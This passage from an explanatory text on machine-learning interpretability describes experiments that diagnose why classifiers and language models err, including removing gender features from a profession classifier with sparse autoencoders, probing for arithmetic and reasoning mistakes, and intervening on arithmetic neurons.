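This gives a = 99.3% and b = 24.5%. The classifier was almost always right when gender and profession agreed, but when they disagreed, its answer matched gender about three times out of four. These results refute both the explanation that it had learned only about professions and the explanation that it used a pure gender rule, which would have got every male nurse and female professor wrong.

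### Changing the training data and retraining

A model's answers can show that it uses snow without showing why it learned to. If the reason is that most wolves in the training set stood in snow, breaking that association should change the errors. To test this, the developer can add photographs until half of the wolves and half of the dogs are in snow, then train a new model. If the snow explanation is right, the new model should get most of the 50 exceptions right. If the first model failed on them because they are blurred, the new one should still fail. The developer should use out-of-fold predictions, because the new model could otherwise get the exceptions right by memorising them.

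Retraining a model on changed data doesn't always show which rule it had learned. Suppose a developer adds 450 photographs of dogs on pale sand to find out whether a model used snow or the light patch. If it used snow, it would already get these right and could go on making the same 50 errors. If it used the light patch, it would get all 450 wrong, so retraining would push it towards a different rule. That rule might well be snow, which would produce the same 50 errors. Retraining replaces the model under investigation, so it's better suited to testing how a rule arose than to identifying the rule.

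Two training runs can also differ by chance, as the 100 BERT runs on identical data did. The developer therefore needs several runs on each version of the data, and preferably a control that changes the data in an irrelevant way. In the chest X-ray study by Sourget and colleagues, training only on men served as such a control.

For the biographies, Marks and colleagues also trained a classifier on all four groups. It got 93.0% of professions right, and its answers matched gender only 49.4% of the time, about chance. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 24.4% to 91.9%. The errors therefore changed as expected if the gender explanation is right. But the researchers included this classifier as a benchmark for another method, and training it required labelled biographies of male nurses and female professors.

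Such data can be hard to get. If every X-ray with pneumonia comes from one hospital and every X-ray without it comes from another, collecting X-rays that separate the disease from the hospital might mean moving sick patients to the other hospital.

### Looking inside a classifier that makes no useful errors

Marks and colleagues wanted a method for this situation. They returned to the classifier trained on male professors and female nurses, and did not use female professors or male nurses to correct it. On this restricted data, a classifier that perfectly recognised gender would give the same answers as one that perfectly recognised profession. No list of errors on this data could distinguish the two classifiers, though their internal computations would differ.

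The researchers used sparse autoencoders to break Pythia's internal activity into features. For each feature, they estimated the effect of switching it off:

effect = loss with the feature set to zero − loss with the feature unchanged.

A large positive effect means that the feature helped the classifier give the correct label. Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients, which measure how fast the loss changes as each feature changes. They kept the 67 features that mattered most.

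They then read examples of text in which each feature was most active and checked which words it made more likely. They judged 55 of the 67 to be irrelevant to the task, mostly because they concerned gender. Some, for example, promoted words associated with women in biographies of women. Finally, they set all 55 to zero and tested the classifier on the four balanced groups:

| Classifier | Answer matches profession | Answer matches gender | Worst group |
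|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, last layer retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on all four groups | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Retraining in the third row used the same male professors and female nurses as before. The new last layer could not simply learn to use gender again, because the features that carried most of that information were now always zero.

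If the classifier had not depended on gender, removing gender features should have made little difference to how often its answers matched gender. That result would have refuted the explanation, but the experiment did not find it. Choosing the features by human judgement also worked at least as well as choosing them with the balanced data. When the researchers used that data to pick the 55 features that contributed most to matching gender, profession accuracy was again 88.5%, but accuracy on the worst group was lower, at 62.9%. The same procedure with 55 individual neurons reached only 75.5% accuracy on profession.

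### How far the gender experiment generalises

One objection is that the researchers did use text in which gender does not always predict profession. They interpreted the features with the Pile, a huge collection of text that surely mentions some male nurses and female professors. A feature that responds to "she" in all kinds of text is easy to recognise as a gender feature. With only the restricted biographies, it would be harder to rule out that the feature responds to "she" only when the person is a nurse.

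Samuel Marks accepts that this possibility would remain open in principle, but he thinks it far-fetched and expects that the restricted biographies would have been enough to interpret the features. His view seems plausible for pronouns. He also expects that ruling out such alternatives could become a more serious problem with larger models and subtler behaviour.

Marks also points out a deeper limit, which is that researchers mostly interpret a feature from the inputs that activate it and the outputs it promotes. Suppose one classifier marks statements as true and another marks them as "what well-informed people believe". If they agree on all the available statements, the features behind them may be active on the same statements too. The features would then be as hard to tell apart as the classifiers. Marks expects the method to fail in this case and suggests studying how features interact.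 Sparse autoencoders also left 1–15% of the variance in Pythia's internal activity unexplained.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with two larger models from Google's Gemma family. This replication changes how we should read the result. The table gives accuracy on profession.

| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
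|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 69.6% | 70.8% |
| Gender features removed | 88.5% | 72.8% | 77.1% |
| Gender features removed, last layer retrained | 93.1% | 94.2% | 96.0% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 90.1% | 94.7% |

In the Gemma models, removing the features lowered the gender measure to 52–53%, close to chance, but hardly improved accuracy on profession. Most of the improvement came from retraining, so the high final accuracy shows that the language model's internal activity contains information about professions, but not that the original classifier used it much.

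The last row shows a simpler method that gives a classifier only measures of how closely the model's internal activity matches a list of named concepts. Its results are close to those of the retrained classifiers on the larger models. Yin and colleagues also propose a way of finding important features that is about eight times faster and performs at least as well on profession, but a person still has to read the features and decide which concern gender.

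### Internal states behind wrong steps

If a wrong step results from a mistaken internal state, the mistake should be detectable in that state before the model writes the step. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with a small GPT-2-style model trained from scratch on artificial school mathematics problems. Each problem describes how quantities depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom, and asks for one of them. Because a program generated the problems, the researchers knew exactly which quantities a solution needed and in what order the model could compute them.

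They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. Before the model wrote its first step, one probe predicted whether a quantity was needed for the answer. At each step, another predicted whether a quantity was both needed and ready to compute. The table gives results for problems with 32 operations, whereas the training problems had at most 21.

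| What the probe reads | Accuracy on all quantities | Accuracy where the model went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is this quantity needed? | 92.0% | 23.6% of 1,566 unnecessary quantities that the model computed |
| Is it needed and ready to compute? | 98.3% | 47.2% of 671 first wrong steps |

The first probe read "needed" for about three quarters of the unnecessary steps, so the fault was usually present before the solution began. If these steps were random slips made while writing, the probe should have been about as accurate on them as on other quantities. The evidence on wrong steps is more mixed, because the second probe gave the correct reading for almost half of them. These figures show only how often a mistake was preceded by a mistaken reading. To forecast mistakes, a developer would need to know how often a mistaken reading leads to one.

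Later probes do make predictions. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, predicted whether a model's three-digit additions were correct with over 90% accuracy, and their probes also worked on word problems that needed only addition. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and Pacchiardi (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, predicted whether a model would answer correctly before it had written anything. A probe trained on trivia questions worked on other tests of knowledge but did poorly on mathematics. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that long reasoning makes success harder to predict. When GPT-OSS-20B was set to reason at length in one test, a simple probe scored 0.64 and a more flexible one 0.76, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

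A probe can predict an error without identifying its cause, since it may be detecting a general sign of difficulty. To test a proposed cause, researchers have to change the model's internal activity and see whether the answer changes.

### Intervening in arithmetic

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, did this for short arithmetic problems in Llama3-8B and other models. They found that the models combine many simple rules, which the researchers call a "bag of heuristics". For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range more likely. Others respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. Each makes 158 slightly more likely, and the combined effect of such neurons is usually enough to make the correct answer the most likely one.

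To test this, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on sums that fitted the pattern fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%, and fell less on other sums. This is good evidence that the neurons contribute to correct answers.

The evidence about errors is more limited. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that the model got right with 50 it got wrong, to test two explanations for the errors. If the model failed because too few heuristics applied, the wrong sums should have had fewer relevant neurons, but on average they had more. If the heuristics applied but gave the correct answer too little support, their total contribution should have been lower for the wrong sums, and it was slightly lower. The comparison refutes the first explanation and gives modest support to the second.

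*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) presents evidence, from interventions, that separate groups of neurons compute the digits in different positions. The finding holds across a range of models and ways of splitting numbers into tokens. Heuristics may still operate within each group, but the overall calculation has more structure than the earlier account of an unordered bag of heuristics suggested.

Wen and colleagues also tested their explanation of carry errors by changing the model's internal state. They averaged the state over sums with a carry of 1 and over similar sums with a carry of 2, then shifted the model's state along the line between the two averages. This changed the digit the model wrote. Changing the digit took a smaller shift for sums the model had got wrong than for sums it had got right, as we would expect if the wrong ones lay close to the boundary between two carries.

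In another experiment, they used probes to read the sum of the digits in the column and the carry from the model, then combined the two to correct its answers. This got 86.7% of digits right. Replacing the column sum with its true value raised this to 90.5%, and replacing the carry instead raised it to 96.0%. Most of the remaining mistakes therefore came from the carry, as the explanation predicts.
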